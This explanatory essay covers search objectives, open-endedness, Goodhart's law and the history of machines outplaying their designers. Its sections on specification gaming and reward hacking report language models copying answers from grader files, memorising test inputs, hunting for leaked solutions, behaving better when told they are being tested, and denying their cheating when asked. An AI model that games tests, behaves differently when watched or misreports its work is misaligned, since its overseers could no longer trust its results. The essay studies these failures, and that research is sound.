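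The fault may not be inevitable. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the single target and gradient descent, but repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained what was left. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the network developed clearer, more symmetrical internal patterns. To test this, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero on all three images, while three standard ways of shrinking a network scored zero. The method worked well only at certain network depths, which differed from image to image, and gradient descent never recovered the original Picbreeder networks.

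Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar faults. In one of their tests, GPT-4o correctly replaced chosen numbers in a list all three times, but failed all three times with words in a sentence. This fits their theory, though the failures may only reflect a tendency to keep sentences grammatical, and six answers are very little evidence. They acknowledge that newer models have stopped making some of these mistakes, and that nobody knows whether this is because the models' internal structure improved or because they were trained on more examples.

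### Did human taste do the work?

Picbreeder had no overall target, but its users knew what faces and animals look like and could tell when an image was becoming interesting. Perhaps the search succeeded because their judgement was a better objective than any formula. Woolley and Stanley reply that users who wanted a particular image often found the site frustrating, so they can't have had special knowledge of how to reach it. But people can recognise a promising image without knowing what it will lead to, so users' judgement may still have guided the search.

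*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the users with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The models learned how the site worked but were given no image to aim for. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each experiment had six runs of 2,000 sessions. In each session, the model completed 20 generations and then published one image.

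With the default settings, the model published dozens of small variations on the same shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. Making some of its selections at random increased the variety, at some cost in quality. Another approach was to give the model a different personality for each session, drawn from a list of up to 1,000. Earle and colleagues measured how closely the images matched a list of 1,824 common objects, how varied they looked, and how varied the captions were when Gemini 2.5 Pro described them:

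| Who chose the images | Match with common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model with default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On these measures, the model with many personalities scored close to the human users, and slightly higher on captions. But Earle and colleagues found the human images more evocative and diverse. They noticed that people made bigger leaps, for example from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

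This is their own impression, and they suggest asking independent judges in future. There is also reason to distrust the numbers, because with many personalities, about 10 to 20% of the archive was noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, and these seem to have inflated the caption score.

Random choices did worse than the models' choices at producing recognisable objects, so taste does matter, but it doesn't have to be human taste. General ability doesn't seem to guarantee taste, because the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

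### Keeping the best of each kind

A designer can pursue a goal and novelty together by using quality-diversity algorithms. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes their aim as finding the largest possible set of solutions that are both different and good.

One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features that distinguish strategies and divides their possible values into cells. The program stores the best strategy found so far in each cell. It then picks a stored strategy, changes it at random, tests the result, and stores the new strategy if its cell is empty or holds a worse one. In an example from *AI-GAs* (2019), a search for fast robots would return the fastest tall, thin robot, the fastest tall, fat robot, the fastest short, thin robot and so on.

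For the parcel robot, each cell could be one of the three exits. The program would keep the best route through each door, even though the window route is better than both. If the window jammed, the designer would already have a good alternative.

Keeping weaker strategies can also help the search find better ones. A random change to a far-door strategy might send the robot through the window faster than the stored window strategy, and the new version would then replace it in the window's cell. *AI-GAs* calls this goal switching and cites research in which it significantly improved results. Picbreeder's users did something similar when they were breeding an image of one thing, saw that it resembled another, and changed their goal.

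Another algorithm, Go-Explore, deals with dead ends more directly. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes it, the program keeps an archive of interestingly different stepping stones. It repeatedly returns to one of them, explores from there, and adds any new ones it finds, until it has a good enough solution. A parcel robot trained this way could still get stuck at the wall, but the archive would also contain places near the doors, and the search could continue from those even though they scored lower.

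There is some evidence that combining the two aims also helps with the Picbreeder targets. Earle and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret as finding that quality diversity helps where evolution towards a single objective fails. If so, similarity to the target was useful information, provided the search also kept images that didn't yet resemble it.

Others have tried to deal with deception by adding objectives, since a search that stops making progress on one may still progress on another. Lehman and Stanley thought this could help, though the objectives might still be deceptive. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues more strongly for this approach, as a way to solve deceptive problems without deliberately maintaining diversity.

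### The general case against objectives

Stanley and Lehman turned these results into a broader argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The stepping stones to an ambitious achievement often don't resemble it, so people who keep only what looks like progress will throw them away. They argue that it is better to collect whatever seems interesting and see where it leads. They point to technologies whose essential parts people developed for other purposes, and to natural evolution, which produced flight and the human brain without aiming at either.

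Their examples are all successes, though, and nobody has counted the aimless searches that led nowhere. Evolution also had a very long time and enormous populations. It had no final goal, but it did require organisms to reproduce for their lineages to continue. Lehman and Stanley had already suggested in 2011 that evolution is partly a search for novelty subject to a minimal criterion. A designer could set such a criterion in the maze with the missing walls, for instance by discarding every robot that stopped outside.

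How badly an objective misleads a search also depends on where the search starts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero could already solve some of its competition problems before reinforcement learning began, so it produced correct answers that training could reward. The Picbreeder runs started from simple random patterns, and the early images that looked most like a skull were not the ones that led to the skull image.

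*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues, applies a more recent version of the argument directly to AI. It argues that a system can go beyond human knowledge only if it keeps producing discoveries that are both novel and learnable. Discoveries are novel if an observer who has studied the earlier ones still can't predict the later ones well. They are learnable if studying more of them makes the rest easier to predict. Random noise on a screen isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help an observer predict what comes next.

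The second condition addresses a weakness of plain novelty search, which could endlessly produce maze robots that stop in slightly different places. But it also makes open-endedness depend on the observer, because what one observer can learn from may be obvious or incomprehensible to another. Hughes and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and putting it into practice is a separate problem. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues wrote that there was still no definitive way to combine open-ended search with gradient descent in training large models.

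## What happens when the stated goal stands in for another goal?

The score that left the parcel robot stuck at the wall did rank a finished delivery above an unfinished one. A proxy objective can rank even the finished results in the wrong order. If the score rewards taking fewer steps, the window route ranks first even if the designer would rather keep the vase intact, and a better search only finds that route sooner.

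Designers use proxies anyway, because the things they care about are often slow, expensive or impossible to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is too general to help a designer much, since some measures work better as targets than others, depending largely on what connects the measure to the goal.

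### Means, effects and shared causes

Suppose the designer wants parcels on the shelf and could score the robot in any of these ways:

| Score | Connection to delivery | Easy way to score without delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the room | a means to delivery | leave without the parcel |
| Weight on the shelf's sensor | an effect of delivery | put a brick on the shelf |
| Quiet running | shares a cause with delivery: well-oiled wheels | stand still |

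Each score might predict good delivery equally well across a hundred ordinary robots. If the designer only wants to buy the best one, the type of connection between score and delivery hardly matters, because a robot with a high score probably delivers well. The type of connection matters once an optimiser can change a robot's behaviour to raise the score.

Rewarding a step toward a goal works as long as that step leads to the goal. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the track. Like the simulated cyclist, the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again instead of finishing the race.

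A score that measures an effect of the goal is a good target only while achieving the goal is the easiest way to raise the score. If bricks would raise the score as well as parcels do, the robot will deliver parcels as long as they are lighter and nearer. When the score and the goal share a cause, the score is a good target only if the optimiser raises it through that cause. A robot scored on quietness could oil its wheels, which would also improve its deliveries, but standing still is quieter and takes less effort.

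### How much of a high score carries over

Even when nothing exploits a proxy, part of a very high score is usually luck. To see how much, put every quantity on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. Suppose five links separate the proxy from the goal, and neighbouring quantities have a correlation of 0.9. In a simple linear model, each link works like this:

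next quantity = 0.9 × previous quantity + noise

The noise averages zero and is independent of the earlier quantities, so each link passes on 90% of a result on average. The correlation between the proxy and the goal is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about one result in 32,000 is at least 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy. For a result exactly 4 standard deviations up, the quantities along the chain are on average 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62 standard deviations up, and the goal is about 2.4 up. This shrinkage is called regression to the mean.

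This problem is fairly mild. A designer who knew the correlation could discount every score by 41%, and a higher score would still mean a better result on average. The calculation is the same whether the stated goal is a means to the real goal, is an effect of it, or shares a cause with it, provided the designer is only choosing among results that arose in the ordinary way.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

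An optimiser can break the usual link between the stated goal and the goal it stands in for, because it keeps whatever raises the score, including strategies that don't advance the other goal.

Imagine a machine whose strategies nearly all score exactly what they are worth to the designer, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one strategy in every 1,000 exploits a fault in the scoring, so it scores 10 and is worth 0. Score and worth still have a correlation of about 0.95, so the proxy looks excellent. An optimiser that draws some strategies at random and keeps the highest scorer gets these results on average, if worth follows a bell curve:

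| Strategies tried | Chance of finding an exploit | Average score of winner | Average worth of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The score keeps rising down the table, while the worth rises and then collapses. The correlation between the two didn't indicate the collapse in advance because it mostly reflects ordinary strategies, and a long search ends up with a very unusual one.

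*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the discrepancy between a proxy and the goal it stands in for. The effect of optimising the proxy depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail, meaning it takes extreme values more often. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers can fall to zero or below. Further optimisation can then worsen results on the goal, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, so they don't establish which case applies to a real system.

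Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the true goal, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

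When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best, the true score followed the curve

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice of answers had moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Larger proxy models generally allowed more improvement before the decline. These experiments are now several years old, and they could locate the peak only because the "true" goal was itself a model that they could consult as often as they liked.

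### What an incomplete objective gives up

Optimisation can also do harm when the scoring has no fault to exploit, simply because the objective leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for a world with several attributes that a person values. Their assumptions are:

- The person's utility, a number that represents how good the world is for them, changes continuously and rises with every attribute.
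- Resources are limited. Each attribute uses some of them, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective rises continuously with the attributes it mentions and ignores at least one of the others.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

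A robot that optimizes an incomplete objective can eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main theorem shows that this is guaranteed for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every utility level, the achievable states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable.

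Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but tells the system only about revenue and quality. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. If no value can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, it might go through these stages:

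| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer gains when the system trades diversity and well-being for revenue and quality, because revenue and quality are scarce. Later, when these are already plentiful, the system gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for a little more of them.

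For the parcel robot, the omitted attribute is the vase, and whether trading it for speed is a mistake depends on how much the designer values it. If the vase is worth 3 steps, the window route is worth −9, which is still better than −11 for the far door. If the vase is worth 20 steps, the window route is worth −26, which is much worse than the far door. The loss can't grow beyond that, because a broken vase can't get any worse. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that can keep getting worse.

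The theorem also describes the long run and doesn't give the point at which the harm begins. It doesn't cover an objective such as "arrive within 12 steps", because a robot that has met that target gains nothing by sacrificing anything else.

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute as it is. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, and the robot would have to leave the vase alone. But the designer omitted some attributes because they were hard to list, and it is difficult to build a robot that protects unlisted attributes.

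Another remedy is to let the person change the objective as the robot works. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the person can react. In that worst case, the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough, the person can list the attributes that currently do the most good per unit of resource, and update the list as things change. On the website, the designer would start with revenue and quality, then stop at the midway stage, when an extra unit of resource would do equal good anywhere.

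Combining the two remedies can do better still. At each step, the person names the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot trades one against the other while keeping the rest fixed. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility and the constraint, this leads to the best achievable state. The method requires a robot that can limit its side effects and a person who can tell what has changed.

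### Too loose or too narrow?

In specification gaming, a system scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red toy block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching it. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. If the blocks are the same size, flipping the red block on the table raises its bottom face as high as stacking it would, so the arm could earn the same reward without doing the harder task.

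The designer's goal failed here because it allowed too much, not because it restricted the machine to a narrow way of behaving. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the blue block's top face. Both conditions shrink the set of acceptable results, and together they exclude the upturned block.

An objective can be loose in this sense even if only one strategy achieves the best score. If the parcel robot is scored only on how few steps it takes, a single route scores best, but the score ignores what happens to the vase. Looseness depends on whether the objective accounts for the things the designer cares about, which can't be measured by counting the strategies it rules out.

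Designers can respond by adding more conditions, but these can rule out good strategies too. Suppose that after losing the vase, the designer orders the robot to use a door. Then somebody moves the replacement vase to a cupboard. The window route is now harmless and 5 steps quicker, but the robot can't use it. An order to keep the vase intact would have allowed the robot to switch, but it wouldn't have protected a cat sleeping on the sill. Banning a method can prevent both harms and benefits that the designer hasn't thought of.

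A loose goal therefore risks bad surprises, and narrowing it to prevent them risks ruling out good ones like move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues think that the same inventiveness produces both kinds of surprise and that nobody has an objective way to tell them apart.

Some proxies have both faults. Scoring delivery robots by quietness, for example, allows a robot that stands still and penalises a noisy one that delivers every parcel. Other proxies are loose because the designer left an assumption unstated. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had presumably assumed that the simulated physics would prevent this.

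### Reward hacking in recent models

Programmers now give language models whole software projects, and they usually use automatic tests as a proxy for whether the program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what such tests miss. In each of 30 tasks, the model could see tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked those features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables or group the results, and a hidden test would check that it can do both in one query. The written specification already required the combinations, so a program that met it should have passed both sets of tests.

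The models passed nearly all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the gap was at most 21 percentage points. For those with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. That is too broad, because a programmer who tried and failed to make two features work together would leave the same kind of gap. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the failures came from lack of skill. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on the visible tests can mean very little.

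Other researchers look for shortcuts in what the models do. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a model had to search a large log file for certain entries. OpenAI's o3 found a file that the grader used and copied the answers from it. Across 13 models, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the exploits, although the two models also differed in other parts of their training.

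An AI system can cheat even when it can recognise that cheating isn't what the user intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection, where it could see the whole scoring program. Researchers showed o3 one of its own plans for cheating and asked 10 times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it beforehand to solve the problem in the intended way made almost no difference to how often it cheated.

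Cheating on this scale makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

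*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

More recent comparisons show large differences between models. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

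The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on Gray Swan's test and 11% on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% on a third benchmark, which is still in development. The tests use different tasks and different definitions of cheating. Gray Swan's definition, for instance, covers an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using.

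A low rate of shortcuts might also mean that a model has recognised the test. In one environment, peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that it was taking part in a benchmark of agent behaviour, and its rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence only reduced the rate from 57% to 53%. This work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to assume a model will behave as well in use as in a test.

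In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult programming tasks and removed the answers by blocking the internet and deleting any later versions of the code that might contain them. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still went looking for the answer at some point. These models typically tried an honest approach first, then searched the project's history, its hidden storage and finally the rest of the computer.

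One of Gui's tasks also shows the danger of a narrow rule. Searching the installed software packages usually counted as cheating, but this task was to repair a fault in how the program found those packages, so an honest engineer would have had to look at them. Banning such searches would have prevented the repair as well as the cheating.

Gui thinks the models learned to look for leaked answers because their training environments had contained them. This is a guess, since he didn't observe the training, but it would explain why the models kept searching when there were no answers to find.

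### Proxies that a system learns for itself

If Gui is right, the models kept a habit from training after it had stopped serving its purpose. A trained system can go beyond habit and adopt a proxy as its own goal, even if the designer's objective contains no mistake.

Hubinger and colleagues, who imagined the agent trained in mazes with red doors, distinguish two ways in which this could happen. They use a cleaning robot as an example:

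- In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the learned goal causes the designer's goal to happen. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean them. But if it finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so, and then sweep it up again.
- In *instrumental alignment*, achieving the designer's goal is a means to the learned goal. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as that is the easiest source of dust. If it finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

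In both cases, the robot would earn good scores in training. A designer's own proxy can be connected to the intended goal in the same ways, since sweeping is a means to a clean floor and a full vacuum cleaner is an effect of cleaning it. Hubinger and colleagues also allow for a shared cause that raises both the learned goal and the designer's. But the designer can read a proxy in the reward function, and may not know about one that the robot has learned.

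Experiments have produced something similar to the imaginary cleaning robots. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert partner that did this correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, although it could observe that it was getting negative rewards.

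Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there. The agent still navigated well, and the reward for visiting the spheres in the right order was correct. But following the partner also earned that reward during training, so training didn't distinguish the two goals.

Another of their examples involves the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the values of the unknowns. Every expression had two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples fitted both the intended rule, which was to ask only for missing values, and the rule "ask at least once".

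In an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. This happened less often when they also moved the coin in some of the training levels, because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

These cases show that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers chose most of the training conditions, and Shah and colleagues call for more research on how likely the problem is in practice. Gopher also may not have had a goal at all, since it might only have been continuing a pattern in its instructions.

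### Does training ever satisfy its objective?

Maier and colleagues make a more general claim, that under realistic conditions a trained system almost never fully satisfies its objective, however well the designer has stated it. They divide the shortfall into three parts, which are easy to see in a parcel robot with a neural network:

- Approximation error: no setting of the network can represent the best possible strategy.
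- Estimation error: the training rooms differ from the rooms where the robot will work, so the best strategy in training isn't the best one in use.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the strategy that scores best in the training rooms.

The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be, and that any one of them is therefore enough to make the system fall short. Suppose the windows are always open in the training rooms but often locked in the real building. The best strategy in training would be to head straight for the window. If training stopped early, while the robot still used the doors, it might do better in the building than a fully trained robot. Part of the optimisation error would then cancel part of the estimation error.

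The total still can't fall below zero, and the errors are very unlikely to cancel exactly, so the claim holds for large systems. It doesn't hold for small ones, since a program that tries all three of the parcel robot's routes and keeps the best satisfies its objective perfectly.

The claim is also weaker than it sounds. A system that makes one tiny mistake in a billion attempts counts as falling short, so knowing that a system falls short isn't enough to judge whether the shortfall matters. Falling short can even help when the objective is a bad proxy. For example, a parcel robot that never discovers the window doesn't break the vase. Krakovna and colleagues note that a poorer algorithm can end up closer to the designer's intent.

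Maier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Nobody can calculate in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm, and they think the harmful case is a plausible default because the proxy leaves so much unconstrained. A limit would have helped in the earlier example with rare exploits, where 100 attempts gave better results than 10,000. But uncertainty about how heavy the tails are isn't evidence that they are heavy. A designer who doesn't know where harm starts also can't tell whether a particular limit is too high to prevent it or so low that most of the benefit is lost.

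The experiments with software gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better optimisation always makes a proxy worse. But they also found that giving a model more attempts at the same program didn't reliably close the gap, and in several cases the worst gaps grew.

Designers can sometimes fix the proxy instead of limiting the search. Thaman found that simple changes, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the rate of exploits by almost 88% without making the models less successful at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution took more work.

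## Can a machine find strategies its designer could not?

A model that copies its answers from the grader's files has found a strategy that its designers didn't want. W. Ross Ashby asked a more ambitious question, which was whether a machine built to play chess could play it better than its designer.

### A random source and a test

Ashby discussed the question at a cybernetics conference in 1952 and published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* the same year. If the designer lists the moves that the machine may consider in each position, the machine can't play better than the best moves on the list. But if the machine takes its moves from a random source, such as electrical noise, and keeps the ones that win, the designer's knowledge of chess doesn't limit what the machine can try.

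A machine that only tests moves from its designer's list might still beat the designer. A designer who thinks of three moves and would have played the worst of them will lose to a machine that tests all three. But to play a move the designer hadn't thought of, a machine needs another source of moves, such as a random one. If one random strategy in 1,000 is better than any the designer knows, a machine that tries 5,000 has a more than 99% chance of drawing at least one of the better ones.

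Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, two engineers in the discussion, objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well as a random one. Both points are correct, but neither implies that a machine can find only the strategies its designer could.

Electrical noise contains no information about chess, so the machine has to learn which moves are good from the results of its games. If every game ends in a win or a loss, each result supplies at most one bit of information, so a thousand games can supply up to a thousand bits that the designer needn't have known.

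A systematic search would also find strategies the designer could not, because listing every possible strategy takes no skill at chess. Randomness only helps with the order in which strategies are tried. If the good ones all happen to be near the end of the list, a machine that starts at the beginning will take a long time to reach them. This hardly matters for chess, since the list is far too long to finish in any order.

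Ashby's argument therefore needs candidates that don't depend on the designer's skill, and a test to sort them. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a collection of his papers, describes how a machine that uses information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put in, because the environment has supplied the rest.

### Amplifying selection

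Ashby developed the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), arguing that producing possible answers is easy but choosing among them is hard. He calculated that, with a suitable code, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write a true equation, but would write false ones just as readily. Ashby observed that as the child learns mathematics, they become less productive and more selective.

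Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He thought a medieval engineer might have argued in the same way that no machine could do more work than its operator. Yet a stoker with a shovel can drive a whole factory. The stoker's muscles only move the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal supplies the power.

A designer can use a little selection to choose something that then does much more selection. A gardener picks a sieve, for example, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measured the gain with an example in which he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits.

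The secretary can do this only because somebody compiled and ordered the directory. The extra selection came from the directory, much as the stoker's extra power came from the coal. So an amplifier needs an outside source of selection as well as a source of candidates. In chess, the rules provide the selection because they determine who has won.

Ashby had also built a working example, the Homeostat, a set of four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the centre. When somebody disturbed the connections so that the needles no longer settled there, the machine tried new settings until they did. The settings came from a table of random numbers that allowed about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which ones would work.

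He hoped that a larger machine of this kind could solve social and economic problems. A designer might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and leave the machine to find an arrangement that achieved all three. Unless it had a good model of the economy, the machine would have to test each arrangement on the economy itself, and every bad one would do real damage.

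The other difficulty is time. If a solution has 1,000 parts and each part has 100 possible settings, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to test. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most problems fall between these extremes. Ashby expected many practical problems to be closer to the easy extreme, because they break into parts and because small changes usually have small effects. He thought chess was unusually hard because moving a rook by one square can change everything.

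Ashby proved that if his kind of machine settles down, it has found a solution, but he did not prove that it will do so in a reasonable time. A designer who can't play well may still have to know how the problem breaks into parts, or which kinds of change are worth trying.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after some hours of learning from its own games. Ashby had discussed the same possibility for chess. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces gained and how freely the pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing and used its past games to work out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. Wiener concluded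 that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

The programmer was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who defended almost exactly that belief in a reply published the same year. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his claim that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel added that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them.

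The two men agreed about what the program did. Samuel had put in the rules, the list of factors and the method of adjusting the weights, but not the final weights. He presumably couldn't have chosen those himself, since he lost to the program that used them. His claim is true only if "put in" covers everything that follows from what he supplied, as 81 follows from Turing's digit puzzle. His remark about intentions is a separate claim about machines' goals, and a program with no goals of its own could still find moves that nobody had thought of.

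Samuel's program could beat him, but his design still limited it in one respect. It played endings clumsily, which Wiener blamed on its using the same strategy throughout the game. When few pieces are left, moving into position matters more than direct attack. With a single set of weights, the program could only have learned the best compromise between endings and the rest of the game, however much it practiced. Wiener suggested a second search for a policy to use once the opponent had few pieces left.

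### Does a search only return what somebody put in?

A later and more mathematical version of Samuel's claim starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Olle Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, explains the theorem with a finite set V of candidates and a finite set S of possible scores. An objective gives each candidate a score from S, so there are |S|^|V| possible objectives, where |S| and |V| are the sizes of the two sets. A search tests one candidate at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the scores so far to decide what to test next.

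The theorem says that any outcome that depends only on the first *k* scores, such as at least one of them being high enough, is equally likely under every search when averaged over all possible objectives. On this average, no algorithm is better than picking candidates blindly.

Three boxes may each contain a prize, which gives 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. A searcher who opens boxes 1 and 2 finds at least one prize in 6 of the 8. A searcher who opens box 3 first and uses its contents to choose the second box also finds a prize in 6. No plan for opening two boxes does better, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in another.

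But suppose boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, which leaves only four arrangements. Opening boxes 1 and 2 finds a prize in two of the four, while opening boxes 1 and 3 finds one in three of the four. A searcher who knows how the boxes are related can use that knowledge to choose which ones to open.

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem against Darwin in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He argued that blind search could never produce a complex animal in the time available and that, by the theorem, no other search does better on average. He concluded that the complexity must already have been present in the evolutionary process or its environment, and that only an intelligence could have put it there.

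With the engineer Robert Marks, Dembski extended this argument to computer searches. They measure how much help a search has had by comparing its chance of success, q, with the chance p that a blind search would succeed:

active information = log₂(q/p)

If 8 strategies out of 1,024 are good, a single blind draw succeeds with probability 1/128. A search that finds a good strategy half the time has 6 bits of active information, because 1/2 is 64, or 2^6, times 1/128. Dembski and Marks argue that finding such a good search among all possible searches is at least as hard as the original problem, a principle they call conservation of information. They conclude that the 6 bits must have come from whoever set up the search, so on this view a successful machine only returns information its designer gave it.

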